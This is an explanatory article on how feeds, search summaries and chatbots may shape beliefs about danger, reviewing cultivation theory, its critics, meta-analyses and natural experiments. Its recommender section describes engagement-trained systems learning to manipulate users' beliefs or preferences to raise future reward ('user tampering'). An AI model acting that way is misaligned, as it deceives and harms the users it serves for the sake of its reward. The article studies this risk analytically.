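# How AI systems that choose what people see can change their beliefs about danger in the world

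## What it means for an AI system to control what a person sees

A curating system is an AI system that selects, orders, summarises or writes what a person sees. Examples include social media feeds, search engines that answer in a paragraph, chatbots, and companion apps (chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner). For most of the twentieth century, editors chose which reports of crime, disease and war reached the public, and everyone who bought the same newspaper got the same front page. Curating systems now do much of the choosing, and they choose separately for each person. A person's information diet is the whole mix of reports that reaches them over weeks or years. Few people see a burglary or an epidemic firsthand, so most of what they know about such dangers comes from this diet.

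AI systems choose most of the news and safety information that Denise, a hypothetical bus driver in Columbus, Ohio, sees. She gets her news from a TikTok feed. A neighbourhood app sends her an alert when its software picks out a post about a prowler or a stolen car. She asks a chatbot whether it is safe to walk home from the depot at night. She doesn't read a newspaper and stopped watching the local television news years ago.

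Her case raises two questions. The first is whether seeing such content changes what she believes about danger and what she then does, such as whether she walks home, buys a second lock, or stops talking to strangers. Communication researchers have long asked this about television. They use the term cultivation for the slow shift of viewers' beliefs towards the world shown on screen, including the belief that the world is meaner than it is. The second question is whether a system rewarded for holding Denise's attention would learn to use that effect. If she opens the app more often when she is more frightened, training might produce a system that keeps her frightened, even though no designer wrote that strategy. This would be learned belief shaping, which means changing a user's beliefs to gain reward, through a strategy found in training.

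Whether a feed frightens Denise is a separate question from whether the system has an incentive to frighten her. The feed could frighten her purely as a by-product of ranking, and a system with a strong incentive to frighten her could fail because her beliefs about her own street hardly change.

### Selecting, summarising and writing

A system that selects and orders items doesn't change their content, only which ones Denise sees and which come first. This gives it considerable power when there are many items to choose from. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how the social network X assembles its main feed and found that each visit starts from about 1,700 candidate posts, far more than anyone will read.

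Emily Weinstein, who studies young people's use of technology at Harvard, told Mineo (2026), in *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'*, about a 16-year-old whose feed was full of posts pushing marriage at 18 and children by 20. The girl knew that this was "not everybody's reality", but still felt that the feed made it look like the expected course of a life. In this one anecdote, noticing the feed's slant did not fully remove its influence.

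Summarising gives the system more control, because it replaces several reports with a short text of its own. Suppose the police announce that burglaries fell across Columbus last year but rose in two districts. A one-line summary could mention only the fall or only the rise and still be accurate. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults came across such summaries at least sometimes in August 2026, and 59% often or extremely often. People can usually still click through to the original reports, but this limits the system's control only over those who do. Among those who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often go through to the source, though they may do so less than they say (Reuters Institute, *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report*, 2026).

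A system that writes has no fixed pool of items to choose from. The chatbot's answer about the walk home did not exist until Denise asked, and nobody else may ever read it. She can also ask follow-up questions, which was the most common use of chatbots for news in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reported by 42% of users. A third had asked a chatbot to judge whether a news source was reliable. The chatbot's answer to that question can then affect how much weight a person gives to reports they see elsewhere.

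Products increasingly combine these kinds of control. X has built its language model, Grok, into the moderation, labelling and ranking of posts, and Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook and Instagram. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model that powers a chatbot.)

### How much of the diet a system controls

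How much control an AI system has depends on what else the person sees. Denise talks to passengers all day and walks down her own street, so she can partly check an alarming feed against her surroundings. She has almost no way to check what it shows her about a city she has never visited. The same app can therefore influence her beliefs about that city much more than her beliefs about her own street.

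Surveys give a rough idea of how much people depend on ranked feeds for news. Across the 48 markets in the Reuters Institute's survey, 54% of respondents get news from social media and video networks, which puts these networks ahead of both television and news organisations' own sites and apps for the first time. The figure isn't limited to ranked feeds, but the big networks usually rank what they show. Only 30% call these networks their main source of news, and 12% use no other source, up from 6% in 2020. Use varies greatly with age. In the United States, 39% of adults under 30 regularly get news on TikTok, up from 9% in 2020, according to Matsa (2026), *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok*.

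Chatbots are a much less common source of news. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people use them for news each week, and only 1% name AI as their main source. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up* (Haner, 2026) reported that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did. The Reuters survey found no increase in the US, but it used different questions and was conducted early in 2026, so both findings may be right.

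An AI system has the most thorough control when it writes what a person sees, but people who get news from chatbots tend to have the widest news diets. The Reuters Institute classes 38% of them as news lovers, compared with 22% of all respondents. The people with the narrowest diets are on feeds. Many of the 12% who use only social and video networks for news have largely given up on it and come across it while doing something else. Some do not realise how much they rely on feeds. A 28-year-old British woman told the institute's researchers that she had not realised "the full extent to which I rely on Instagram for news."

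Using several apps may not give a person a more varied view of the world. Denise uses three, each from a different company. *Agentic AI (2026)*, a paper on how platforms treat their users, describes the large platforms as having converged on the same evidence of what people want: how long they linger, whether they finish a video, and what they share and comment on. If alarming items do well on those measures, all three apps may favor them, and Denise will take the agreement between the apps as confirmation.

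### Recommenders, engagement and reward

A recommender is a program that picks which items to show a particular user from a large pool. Most social media recommenders are designed to increase engagement, which is measured use of the product, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems (2022)* describes the usual steps: moderation removes banned material, a first pass gathers plausible candidates, a model scores each one, and a last pass adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to add variety. The scores depend mainly on engagement, though companies mix in many other signals.

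X has published enough to show the scoring step in some detail. According to the documentation that X (2026) released with its code, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of about fifteen actions on a post, such as liking it, replying, lingering on it or blocking its author. The program then adds these up:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Actions like blocking and reporting carry negative weights, and the positive weights vary widely. In the version that X released in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster? (2026)*, a study of ranking on X, gives the reply weight as 13.5, which makes a like worth 0.5. It also reports that X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026.

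Suppose Denise has a 4% chance of replying to a post about a break-in and a 5% chance of liking it, while a post about the new library has a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like. Under the old weights, the break-in post scores 0.565 and the library post 0.1175, a ratio of nearly five to one. With the reply weight at 5.0 and the like weight still at 0.5, the scores are 0.225 and 0.075, or three to one. The break-in post scores higher under both sets of weights, even though Denise is twice as likely to like the library post.

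A high score is therefore poor evidence that the user is glad to have seen the post. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people reply because something angers them, click because they want to find out more, and watch because they are tempted. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms (2026)* adds that high-volume behaviour mostly reflects quick emotional reactions, so a model that fits the behaviour well will fit those reactions. Companies have tried to fix the measure. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube changed its target from clicks to watch time and session length, partly because clicks had favoured misleading titles and thumbnails. The change also benefited YouTube's advertising business.

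Session length differs from a click in another way: it depends on what happens after the present choice. Reinforcement learning is a method built for targets of that sort. The system takes an action (here, showing an item), receives a reward (a number that the developers compute from what the user does), and adjusts itself so that actions which led to more reward become more frequent. Nobody tells it how to earn the reward. The horizon is how far ahead the system counts the reward that follows from its present action. In the standard formulation a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the horizon, and training pushes up the sum

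reward now + γ × reward one step later + γ² × reward two steps later + …

If the system shows Denise a self-contained video, she watches for six minutes today. If it shows her the first half of a two-part story, she watches for four minutes today and comes back tomorrow for five more. When γ is 0, only today's minutes count, so the self-contained video is worth more, 6 to 4. When γ is 0.9, the two-part story is worth 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5, which beats the self-contained video's 6. The two-part story is worth more whenever γ is above 0.4.

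There is nothing wrong with using a cliffhanger to bring Denise back tomorrow. But tomorrow's visit also depends on the state she is in then, which the items she sees today can change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems (2022)* argues that long-horizon training gives a system a direct incentive to shift its users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. The researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans use the term "user tampering" for a related strategy, in which a recommender changes users' opinions to raise later engagement.

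Outsiders often can't tell whether a given product has a long horizon. X's published formula scores the user's response to the current post and has no term for whether the user returns next week. But people choose the weights in the formula. If a team tries several sets of weights and keeps the one that brings the most users back after a month, the team has given the product a longer horizon without any reinforcement learning in the model.

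### Beliefs and preferences

Believing that her street is dangerous is different from liking crime stories, and Denise could do either without the other. The belief is about the world, so it can be wrong, and police records or a survey of victims would help to show that. Liking crime stories is a preference, which no record could show to be mistaken. The two also affect her behavior differently. She spends her evenings on crime stories because she likes them, but she may stay indoors if her perceived risk is high. Perceived risk is a person's own estimate of how likely or how serious a harm is.

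Recommenders mostly cannot tell why a person watched something. *Recognising the importance of preference change (2022)* describes how they infer what users want from past behaviour, and how platforms have largely dropped stated ratings because these predicted behaviour less well. If Denise watches three videos about break-ins because she is worried about her back door, the log is the same as if she had watched them for fun, and the recommender will show her more of them either way.

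The research literature also blurs the line between preferences and beliefs. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems (2022)* lists preferences, opinions and beliefs together as hidden states of the user that a recommender can act on, but then mainly discusses preferences, as most of the technical work does. Applying results about preferences to beliefs requires an extra argument, because experience can contradict beliefs about danger, as when Denise walks home and nothing happens, in a way that it can't contradict tastes.

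### Misinformation, propaganda and filter bubbles

A feed can mislead people even when everything in it is true. A city the size of Columbus has enough real break-ins to fill a feed every night of the year. Every item Denise saw could pass a fact-check, and she might still end up with a badly inflated idea of her own risk, because the feed would show her break-ins out of proportion to how often they happen. Public worry about online news centres on falsehood, which is also a real problem. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 62% of people were concerned about what is real and what is fake online.

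Unlike propaganda, a slant that a model learns doesn't require anyone to intend a message. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist in Hamburg, drew this distinction in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, commenting on the code X released in January 2026. He thinks Elon Musk, X's owner, no longer needs programmers to write a political slant into the feed, because the model "has learned that anger keeps people on the platform." Wiedemann clearly thinks Musk welcomes the result. So a learned slant can match what an owner wants, and the same feed could come from either.

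His comment is an expert's reading of the code, not a measurement of the feed. The published code alone is also not enough to establish how the feed behaves. When Bekavac and Mayer audited the earlier release, from 2025, they found 13 places where the running system relied on a model, list or setting that X had not published. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

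The activist Eli Pariser popularised the phrase "filter bubble" in 2011 to describe how personalisation surrounds people with views they already hold. The concern here is whether a feed gives people an accurate view of the world, and a feed full of disagreement can also mislead them. Jay Van Bavel (2026) argues in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* that social media amplifies a small set of extreme voices, so users misjudge what most people think. Someone who spends an evening reading furious opponents is not in a filter bubble, but may still come away with a false idea of what the typical opponent believes. Perceived danger also need not follow party lines. Denise and a neighbour who votes the other way could see entirely different posts about the break-ins, blame different people for them, and both overestimate how many there were.

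## Cultivation theory and the belief in a mean world

George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, began studying violence on American television in the late 1960s for a national commission on the causes of violence. Others were already testing whether people who watched violence went on to behave violently. According to Callanan and Rosenberger's *Cultivation Theory*, Gerbner was more concerned with how television's repeated patterns shape people's view of society. In *Living with Television*, Gerbner and Gross (1976) gave the theory its best-known form, which holds that television shows far more violence than there is in real life and that people who watch a lot of television are more likely to believe the world is mean and dangerous. Gerbner's team called this belief the mean world syndrome.

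The research had three parts. Institutional process analysis examines how the organisations that make television decide what to show. (A modern counterpart would be a study of why X gave a reply so much more weight than a like.) Message system analysis measures what appears on the screen. Cultivation analysis surveys viewers to see whether their beliefs resemble what is on the screen. These surveys make up most of the published work and have drawn most of the criticism.

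### Television violence and the "television answer"

Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980), in *Trends in network television drama*, analysed 1,674 programmes broadcast between 1967 and 1979. They counted only clear physical violence, meaning hurting or killing someone or credibly threatening to. From 1969 on, 54.5% of major characters in prime-time drama committed or suffered violence, as did 79.4% of those in weekend daytime programmes, which were mainly for children. Women, especially older women, were more likely to be victims than attackers. Figures for real violent crime in the United States ranged from 0.41 crimes a year per 100 people, in police records from 1973, to 3.3 in a 1974 survey. A character's part in a story is shorter than a year of someone's life, so the figures don't give an exact ratio, but the gap is clearly very wide.

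The team then wrote survey questions that had a "television answer", meaning the answer closer to what viewers see on the screen. One question asked people whether their chance of being involved in violence in any given week was about one in ten or about one in a hundred. The television answer is one in ten. The researchers compared light viewers, who watched for less than two hours a day, with heavy viewers, who watched for more than four. In the national survey they used for 1975, 21% of people were light viewers and 33% were heavy viewers. They called the gap between the two groups the cultivation differential:

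cultivation differential = % of heavy viewers giving the television answer − % of light viewers giving it

The table shows results for two statements from a national survey in March 1979. In both cases, agreeing is the television answer.

| Statement | Who answered | Light viewers who agreed | Heavy viewers who agreed | Cultivation differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime is rising | All adults | 94% | 98% | +4 |
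| Elderly people are the likeliest victims of violent crime | Aged 18–29 | 71% | 68% | −3 |
| Elderly people are the likeliest victims of violent crime | Aged 30–54 | 74% | 78% | +4 |
| Elderly people are the likeliest victims of violent crime | Over 55 | 75% | 88% | +13 |

Nearly everyone thought crime was rising, so heavy viewers' answers could not differ much from other people's. Most people in every group believed the false statement about elderly people, however much television they watched. Gerbner and colleagues said the result for people over 55 was among the strongest they had ever found.

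Giving the television answer does not reliably separate people who are wrong about the world from people who are right. Even the highest crime figure above, 3.3 per 100 people a year, puts the weekly chance of violence at roughly one in 1,600. The survey's "correct" answer of one in a hundred was therefore also far too high, unless people counted scuffles and threats that they would never describe as crimes. A heavy viewer who chose one in ten was further from the truth than a light viewer who chose one in a hundred, but neither had an accurate option to choose.

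### The Mean World Index

Gerbner's team measured mistrust with the Mean World Index, which combined three questions from the sociologist Morris Rosenberg's "faith in people" scale. Respondents say whether most people would take advantage of them or treat them fairly, whether they can trust most people or need to be careful, and whether people generally try to help others or just look after themselves. The team counted the suspicious reply to each question as the television answer.

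None of the three questions mentions crime or violence. A high score means that a person distrusts other people, but someone can distrust others without expecting to be attacked. Denise might think most passengers would cheat her out of a fare if they could, and still feel safe walking home.

In national surveys from 1975 and 1978, hours of viewing and scores on the index had a small correlation of .12. (Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship.) Controlling for age, sex, education, income, race and several other factors at the same time did not remove the relationship.

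Researchers now distinguish two kinds of cultivation effect. First-order effects are changes in estimates of how often something happens, such as the percentage of crimes that are violent. Official records can show whether such an estimate is right. Second-order effects are changes in attitudes, values and broader beliefs, such as the mistrust that the Mean World Index measures. *Cultivation and the dual process of dangerous and competitive worldviews* (Abdallah and Jöckel, 2022) describes both kinds in detail.

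The two probably arise in different ways. People seldom have an estimate of the violent crime rate in mind. They form one when asked, partly from the examples they remember, and television supplies plenty of violent examples. Attitudes seem to form during viewing and depend more on how absorbed the viewer is in the story. Abdallah and Jöckel cite experiments in which changing the conditions at the moment of recall had little influence on second-order effects. If this account is right, showing Denise the burglary statistics for her street could correct her estimate but leave her just as suspicious of strangers.

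### Mainstreaming and resonance

By 1980, Gerbner's team had found that the relationship between viewing and fear varied widely between groups, and that in some groups people who watched more were less afraid. They added two ideas to the theory to explain this.

Mainstreaming means that heavy viewing brings people with different starting points towards a shared view. On the question about the weekly chance of violence, for example, 84% of both light and heavy viewers on low incomes gave the television answer. Among people on higher incomes, only 62% of light viewers did, while heavy viewers came close to the low-income figure. The shared view can also be less fearful than a group's starting point. Non-white respondents scored higher overall on the Mean World Index than white respondents, but among them, heavier viewers scored slightly lower than lighter viewers (a correlation of −.10). Among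 white respondents, more viewing went with more mistrust.

Resonance means that television has a stronger effect when it matches a person's own circumstances. Gerbner and colleagues describe people in high-crime areas as getting a "double dose" of the message, from their surroundings and from the screen. They tested this with an index of five questions about crime and violence. The surveys didn't record local crime rates, so the researchers used income instead, assuming that poorer city residents lived in more dangerous areas. The correlation between viewing and the index was .26 for low-income city residents (.13 after controls) and .05 for high-income city residents (zero after controls). The result for people over 55 in the table is another example, because a message about elderly victims concerns them most directly.

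Together, mainstreaming and resonance can fit almost any result. Low-income respondents showed no relationship between viewing and fear on one question, which Gerbner's team explained by mainstreaming. Low-income city residents showed the strongest relationship on the five-question index, which the team explained by resonance. The team suggested as a rule of thumb that resonance applies to issues of particular personal relevance and mainstreaming applies more generally, but the weekly chance of meeting violence is surely relevant to people in dangerous areas too. The team also acknowledged another explanation for the lack of a relationship among low-income respondents, which is that if 84% of a group already give the television answer, heavy viewing cannot raise the figure by much.

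Mainstreaming also depends on heavy users seeing similar messages. In Gerbner's day, most Americans chose from a few networks and, he argued, watched without much selection, so he could treat hours of viewing as a measure of exposure to one set of messages. When a system assembles a separate feed for each person, heavy users may have no common view to converge on. Abdallah and Jöckel think this objection goes too far, because research on media use finds that people still meet broadly consistent messages across television, streaming and social media. Resonance applies more easily to personalised feeds, because a feed that follows Denise's interest in her own area will show her more of the reports that, according to the theory, should affect her most.

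### Neighbourhood crime, missing controls and non-viewers

Heavy viewers differ from light viewers in many other ways. They tend to be older and poorer, for instance, and either could make a person more fearful. Most early criticism of cultivation research was about whether Gerbner's team had properly accounted for such differences.

The psychologists Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald (1979) surveyed people in areas of Toronto with different crime rates. Heavy television viewers were more afraid of their surroundings overall, but viewing no longer predicted fear once the researchers accounted for neighbourhood crime. The obvious interpretation is that people in dangerous neighbourhoods watch more television and have more to fear, and that television itself doesn't make them more afraid.

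Gerbner and colleagues pointed out that Doob and Macdonald had still found a relationship among people in high-crime areas, which they attributed to resonance. This explanation fits the Toronto data, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Their own supporting test used income in place of crime, so something else about poor city districts could have been responsible. Later research on news provided better evidence. Romer, Jamieson and Aday (2003), in *Television news and the cultivation of fear of crime*, analysed two sets of national survey data and a survey of more than 2,300 Philadelphia residents. People who watched more local television news were more afraid of crime, regardless of local crime rates. This answers Doob and Macdonald's objection for local news, which is full of crime reports, but gives less support to Gerbner's original claim, which was mainly about drama.

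The sociologist Michael Hughes (1980) reanalyzed the national surveys that Gerbner's team had used. The team had usually controlled for one factor at a time, comparing heavy and light viewers within each age group, then within each level of education. If heavy viewers are more fearful because they are older, poorer and less educated, controlling for one of these factors leaves the other two, so television still appears to matter. When Hughes controlled for many factors at once, most of the effects disappeared.

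Gerbner and colleagues accepted that the overall correlation with television viewing disappeared under controls for one of their measures, a set of questions about alienation, such as whether it is fair to bring a child into the world. They replied that a correlation could still exist within some groups. After all the controls, it was −.03 for people who had not finished high school, .01 for those who had finished but had not gone to college, and .14 for people with some college education. They interpreted this as mainstreaming, since educated people were the least alienated to begin with. The reply is reasonable, but the .14 correlation comes from the smallest of the three groups, about 240 people, and dividing a survey into enough groups is likely to produce a correlation in one of them by chance.

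Paul Hirsch, also a sociologist, found a different problem when he reanalysed the same surveys in 1980 and 1981. Gerbner had counted people who watched no television as light viewers. When Hirsch separated the two groups, the non-viewers gave more fearful or alienated answers than the light viewers on many questions. If television makes people afraid, people who never watch it should be the least afraid. Hirsch's title mentioned the scary world of the non-viewer, a reference to Gerbner and Gross's 1976 magazine article "The Scary World of TV's Heavy Viewer".

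Gerbner's team answered that non-viewers were too few and too unusual to matter much. This is partly fair, because in a country where nearly everyone watched television, a person who never did might be isolated or ill, and fearful for that reason. But very heavy viewers are also unusual, and Gerbner's team did not exclude their answers for that reason.

Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, thought that the literature had demonstrated a cultivation effect, but complained that many researchers were ignoring their critics. He especially criticized how they measured viewing. Every study relied on people's own reports of how much they watched. When two researchers compared viewing diaries with answers to general questions about viewing habits, the results mostly agreed poorly. The boundaries between groups of viewers also changed from study to study. By the definitions Potter collected,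 someone who watched for three hours a day would be a medium viewer in two studies, a heavy viewer in a third and an "excessive" viewer in a fourth. Researchers who can move these boundaries after seeing the data can unintentionally pick the ones that make their result look strongest.

### What a correlation of about .1 means

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it depends less on the choices made in any single one. In *Cultivation and social media*, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023) pooled 460 results from 66 independent samples and found an average correlation of .123 between social media use and the attitudes and beliefs that the studies measured. Their earlier meta-analysis of television research pooled 3,842 results from 406 samples going back to the 1970s and found an average correlation of .107. The television figure stayed fairly stable across the decades, despite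 the arrival of cable and streaming. Michael Morgan was also an author of the 1980 report with Gerbner, so this assessment comes from people who have long defended the theory.

A correlation of .107 is small, with viewing accounting for about 1% of the variation in beliefs (.107 squared is .011). If 200 people were split evenly into heavier and lighter viewers, about 53 of the 100 heavier viewers would see the world as meaner than the typical person does, compared with about 47 of the 100 lighter viewers. This assumes that viewing and beliefs both follow the usual bell curve. Nobody could tell much about Denise's beliefs from her screen time. A small average effect can still matter across a population, if it is causal. Among a million heavier viewers, about 34,000 more people would be on the fearful side than with an even split.

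The true relationship may be larger than this, because people report their own viewing inaccurately and measurement error weakens a correlation. If reported hours had a correlation of .7 with actual hours, a true correlation of .15 would be measured as about .105. But the television studies with smaller samples tended to find larger effects. This often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, which would make the average too high.

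In the television meta-analysis, total viewing had a stronger relationship with beliefs than viewing of particular genres, as Gerbner would have expected. In the social media meta-analysis, exposure to specific types of content had a stronger relationship than general use. Perhaps this is because an hour of television in 1980 contained much the same things for everyone, whereas an hour on TikTok could contain almost anything. If so, studies that measure only Denise's time on the app will tend to underestimate her feed's effect on her. The social media correlation was lower in studies that measured active use and higher in younger samples.

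None of these figures establishes what causes what. Fear could lead people to stay at home and watch more television, or something else, such as poverty or poor health, could lead to both the fear and the viewing. The correlation could also understate television's influence. Gerbner and colleagues argued that if nearly everyone absorbs the same messages, there is no unexposed group to compare with, so the difference between light and heavy viewers shows only part of the effect.

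Following the same people over time can help show whether heavy viewing comes before fear or after it. Gerbner's team gave questionnaires to New Jersey schoolchildren over three years and published results for 349 of them. Those who watched more television in the second year were more mistrustful and fearful in the third, even after the researchers accounted for their second-year scores, IQ and social class. But fear and mistrust also seemed to influence later viewing. Among boys who were already fearful, those who watched more became less afraid. Because the children chose how much to watch, an unmeasured difference between them could still explain the results.

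### Digital television in Italy

A stronger test needs something to change what people watch for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. *News Media and Crime Perceptions* (Mastrorocco and Minale, 2018) uses Italy's switch to digital television as such a change.

Until 2007, Italians could receive only about seven national channels for free. Six of them had about 85% of the audience. Three belonged to the public broadcaster, Rai, and three to Mediaset, the company of Silvio Berlusconi, who was prime minister for much of the decade. Taken together, these six channels ran about twice as many crime stories in their evening news as the one independent national channel, LA7. Crime in Italy was stable or falling, yet about 80% of people believed it was rising.

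Between November 2008 and June 2012, the country turned off its analogue signal one area at a time, and households gained more than 50 free channels within days. The government paid for the decoders people needed. Viewers quickly moved to the new channels, which cut the six channels' share of the early-evening audience by a little over eight percentage points, about a tenth of what it had been. Of the six, those with the most crime news lost relatively more viewers. The new channels mostly showed films, entertainment and children's programmes, and about 95% of their audience watched channels with no news.

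The dates of the switch make this a natural experiment, an event that sorts people into groups almost as randomly as a researcher would. Local politicians could not change the deadlines, which depended on how similar the areas' transmission equipment from the 1950s was. Regions that switched early had similar income, unemployment, education and murder rates to regions that switched late. For a couple of years, people in neighbouring regions such as Campania and Calabria had different channels to choose from only because of where they lived.

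Mastrorocco and Minale used a national household survey that asks people each year to name up to three priority problems for the country. Their measure of concern was whether a person named crime, which 57% did. In simplified form, they estimated

concern about crime = α × switched + personal characteristics + regional conditions + region + year + error

where "switched" is 1 if the person's region had already gone digital and 0 if it hadn't. The region term removes lasting differences between places, and the year term removes changes that affected the whole country. What remains, α, is the effect of the switch. Suppose that the share of people who named crime fell from 60% to 52% in a region that switched, and from 60% to 57% over the same period in one that had not. The three-point fall would have happened anyway, so the estimate of α would be minus five points. These numbers are invented,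 but the method, called difference-in-differences, works in this way.

Concern about crime fell after the switch, mostly among people aged 50 and over. In this group, the probability of naming crime dropped by about 8.3 percent. If this is a relative drop from a starting level near the overall average of 57%, about five people in every hundred stopped naming crime. The change began within months and continued to grow. Older Italians watched more television than younger ones and used the internet and other sources less, so the switch changed a larger share of the information they received. The result fits the idea that a source influences people more when they have little else to compare it with.

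The researchers also checked whether people had lost interest in public affairs, and concluded that this did not explain the fall in concern about crime. After the reform, concern followed actual crime rates more closely. Local governments in areas that had switched spent less on police, which suggests that the change in opinion had practical consequences.

This is good evidence that cutting people's exposure to crime news can reduce their concern about crime, but it is not quite a test of Gerbner's theory. He attributed fear largely to television as a whole, with drama at its centre, whereas the Italian viewers became less concerned while watching less news and more entertainment. Naming crime as a national priority is also different from expecting to be a victim. A person could stop naming crime because unemployment worried them more, and still think their own street was just as dangerous.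 Finally, the survey data ended in 2010, so the estimates come from the regions that switched early.

### Five days of crime alerts

Amanda Benjamin, a psychologist in New York, tested alerts much more like the ones Denise gets on her phone. Apps such as Citizen, which has more than nine million users, notify people about nearby crimes as they happen. In a five-day study for her doctoral dissertation, *Alerted and Anxious?* (2025), Benjamin randomly assigned 160 adults in New York City to receive either alerts about crimes such as burglaries, shootings and assaults, or neutral alerts about subjects such as community events, animal sightings and transport.

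Drawing partly on cultivation theory, Benjamin predicted that the crime alerts would make people feel more at risk and more anxious. She also expected the alerts to make people more confident that they could keep themselves safe, and less confident that their community could act together. None of these effects was statistically significant at the conventional level.

Random assignment avoids a persistent problem in cultivation surveys, because fearful people could not choose to be in the group that got the crime alerts. But the experiment was small for the effects at issue. A correlation of .107 corresponds roughly to a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two equal groups. With 80 people in each group, a single comparison would detect that difference only a little more than a quarter of the time. Benjamin's repeated measurements may have raised that chance somewhat. The result is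 therefore evidence against the idea that a few days of alerts make most people much more afraid, but it is weak evidence on whether alerts have an effect as small as the average one in cultivation research.

Participants' history of victimisation, views of their neighbourhood and existing crime-news habits mattered more than the alerts they received, and all strongly predicted how they responded. These findings were exploratory. Benjamin had not predicted them and did not randomly assign participants a neighbourhood or a news habit. New Yorkers who follow crime news may have had little left to learn from five more days of it. The Italian viewers had months to adjust to seeing less crime on television, and their concern was still falling well after the first few months.

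## How a selection of true reports distorts estimates of danger

Denise has never counted the break-ins in Columbus, so if someone asks her how common they are, she has to rely on what she can remember. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued that people often judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

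In a test unrelated to danger, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of English words or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. The typical guess was that a letter was twice as common in first place. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, and people seem to have taken this ease as evidence that such words are more common. In another version of the test, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

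### Reminding people of television

The marketing researcher L. J. Shrum used availability to explain first-order cultivation effects, which are television's effects on viewers' estimates of how common things are. He argued that when a survey asks for such an estimate, heavy viewers quickly recall examples from television and don't consider where those examples came from.

If this explanation is right, heavy viewers should give higher estimates and give them faster. O'Guinn and Shrum asked students how common the trappings of a wealthy life were, and found both patterns among those who watched a lot of soap operas. The textbook chapter *Media Priming and Accessibility* cites several later studies that support the explanation.

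Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn (1998), in *The Effects of Television Consumption on Social Perceptions*, tested the other half of the account, that viewers fail to discount what they saw on television. In two experiments, they reminded some people of television before asking for estimates, for instance by first asking how much they watched. Without a reminder, heavy viewers' estimates were closer to the world shown on television than light viewers' estimates were. The reminder reduced this difference. Heavy viewers could apparently discount the television examples, but didn't unless prompted.

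The result also helps show whether television causes people to think crime is more common, which the surveys of Gerbner's time could not settle. Someone who thinks crime is common because she lives among it has no reason to lower her estimate after being asked about television. But people may have guessed from that question what the researchers were testing, and heavy viewers may have lowered their estimates to avoid looking gullible.

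### Evidence that people already discount the media

The standard example of how availability affects estimates of danger is a 1978 study by the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues. They asked Americans to estimate the yearly deaths from 41 causes and compared the answers with official figures and newspaper coverage. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but newspapers reported it 9.6 times as often, so a homicide was about 12 times as likely as a suicide to be reported. The researchers concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes, and they suggested news coverage as a possible reason.

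Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed their data with data from two later studies he had helped run in Germany and Switzerland. The media overrepresented dramatic causes of death in all three datasets, but people's estimates were skewed the same way only in the 1978 data. Together, the datasets gave moderate evidence that people did not misjudge dramatic causes differently from quiet ones. Deaths among people's friends, relatives and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did.

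This seriously challenges the idea that people absorb whatever the news shows them most, but it doesn't rule out a large effect on beliefs about crime. Pachur compared how people ranked causes of death, which he describes as a conservative measure of distortion. Someone who thought homicide killed five times as many people as it does could still rank it below heart disease and most cancers. The three studies also had only 204 participants in total.

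Pachur suggests that people keep track of where their examples came from and give less weight to sources they consider unrepresentative. Shrum and colleagues found that people could do this but needed a reminder. The findings may differ because most adults have known several people who died, so they don't have to rely on the news when thinking about death, whereas many have never known anyone who was robbed at gunpoint. A neighbourhood app could make this discounting harder, because a post about a prowler reads like news from an acquaintance even when software chose it from thousands of posts.

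### Risk to society and risk to oneself

In 1984, the psychologists Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook proposed the impersonal impact hypothesis, which holds that media reports change people's views of how common or serious a problem is in society much more than their views of their own risk. Their three studies supported it. For example, a person could watch a week of reports about burglary, decide that the country has a burglary problem, and feel no less safe at home.

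The idea fits two results from cultivation research. When Italians began seeing less crime news, fewer of them named crime as a priority for the country, which is a judgement about society. New Yorkers who received crime alerts for five days did not report feeling significantly more at risk themselves. Neither study tested the idea directly, and the New York one was small.

The difference is likely because people can check reports against their own experience, as Denise can with her walk home. But the hypothesis dates from a time when most news was about other places. Denise learns almost nothing about the safety of her walk from a report of a stabbing in another state, whereas an alert about her own street concerns both society and her. Tyler and Cook's studies can't settle whether such an alert would change her view of danger in society, her view of her own risk, or both.

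### Selection neglect

Memory causes some of these errors, but people also misjudge selected evidence when all of it is in front of them. Selection neglect means treating selected cases as if they were a fair sample.

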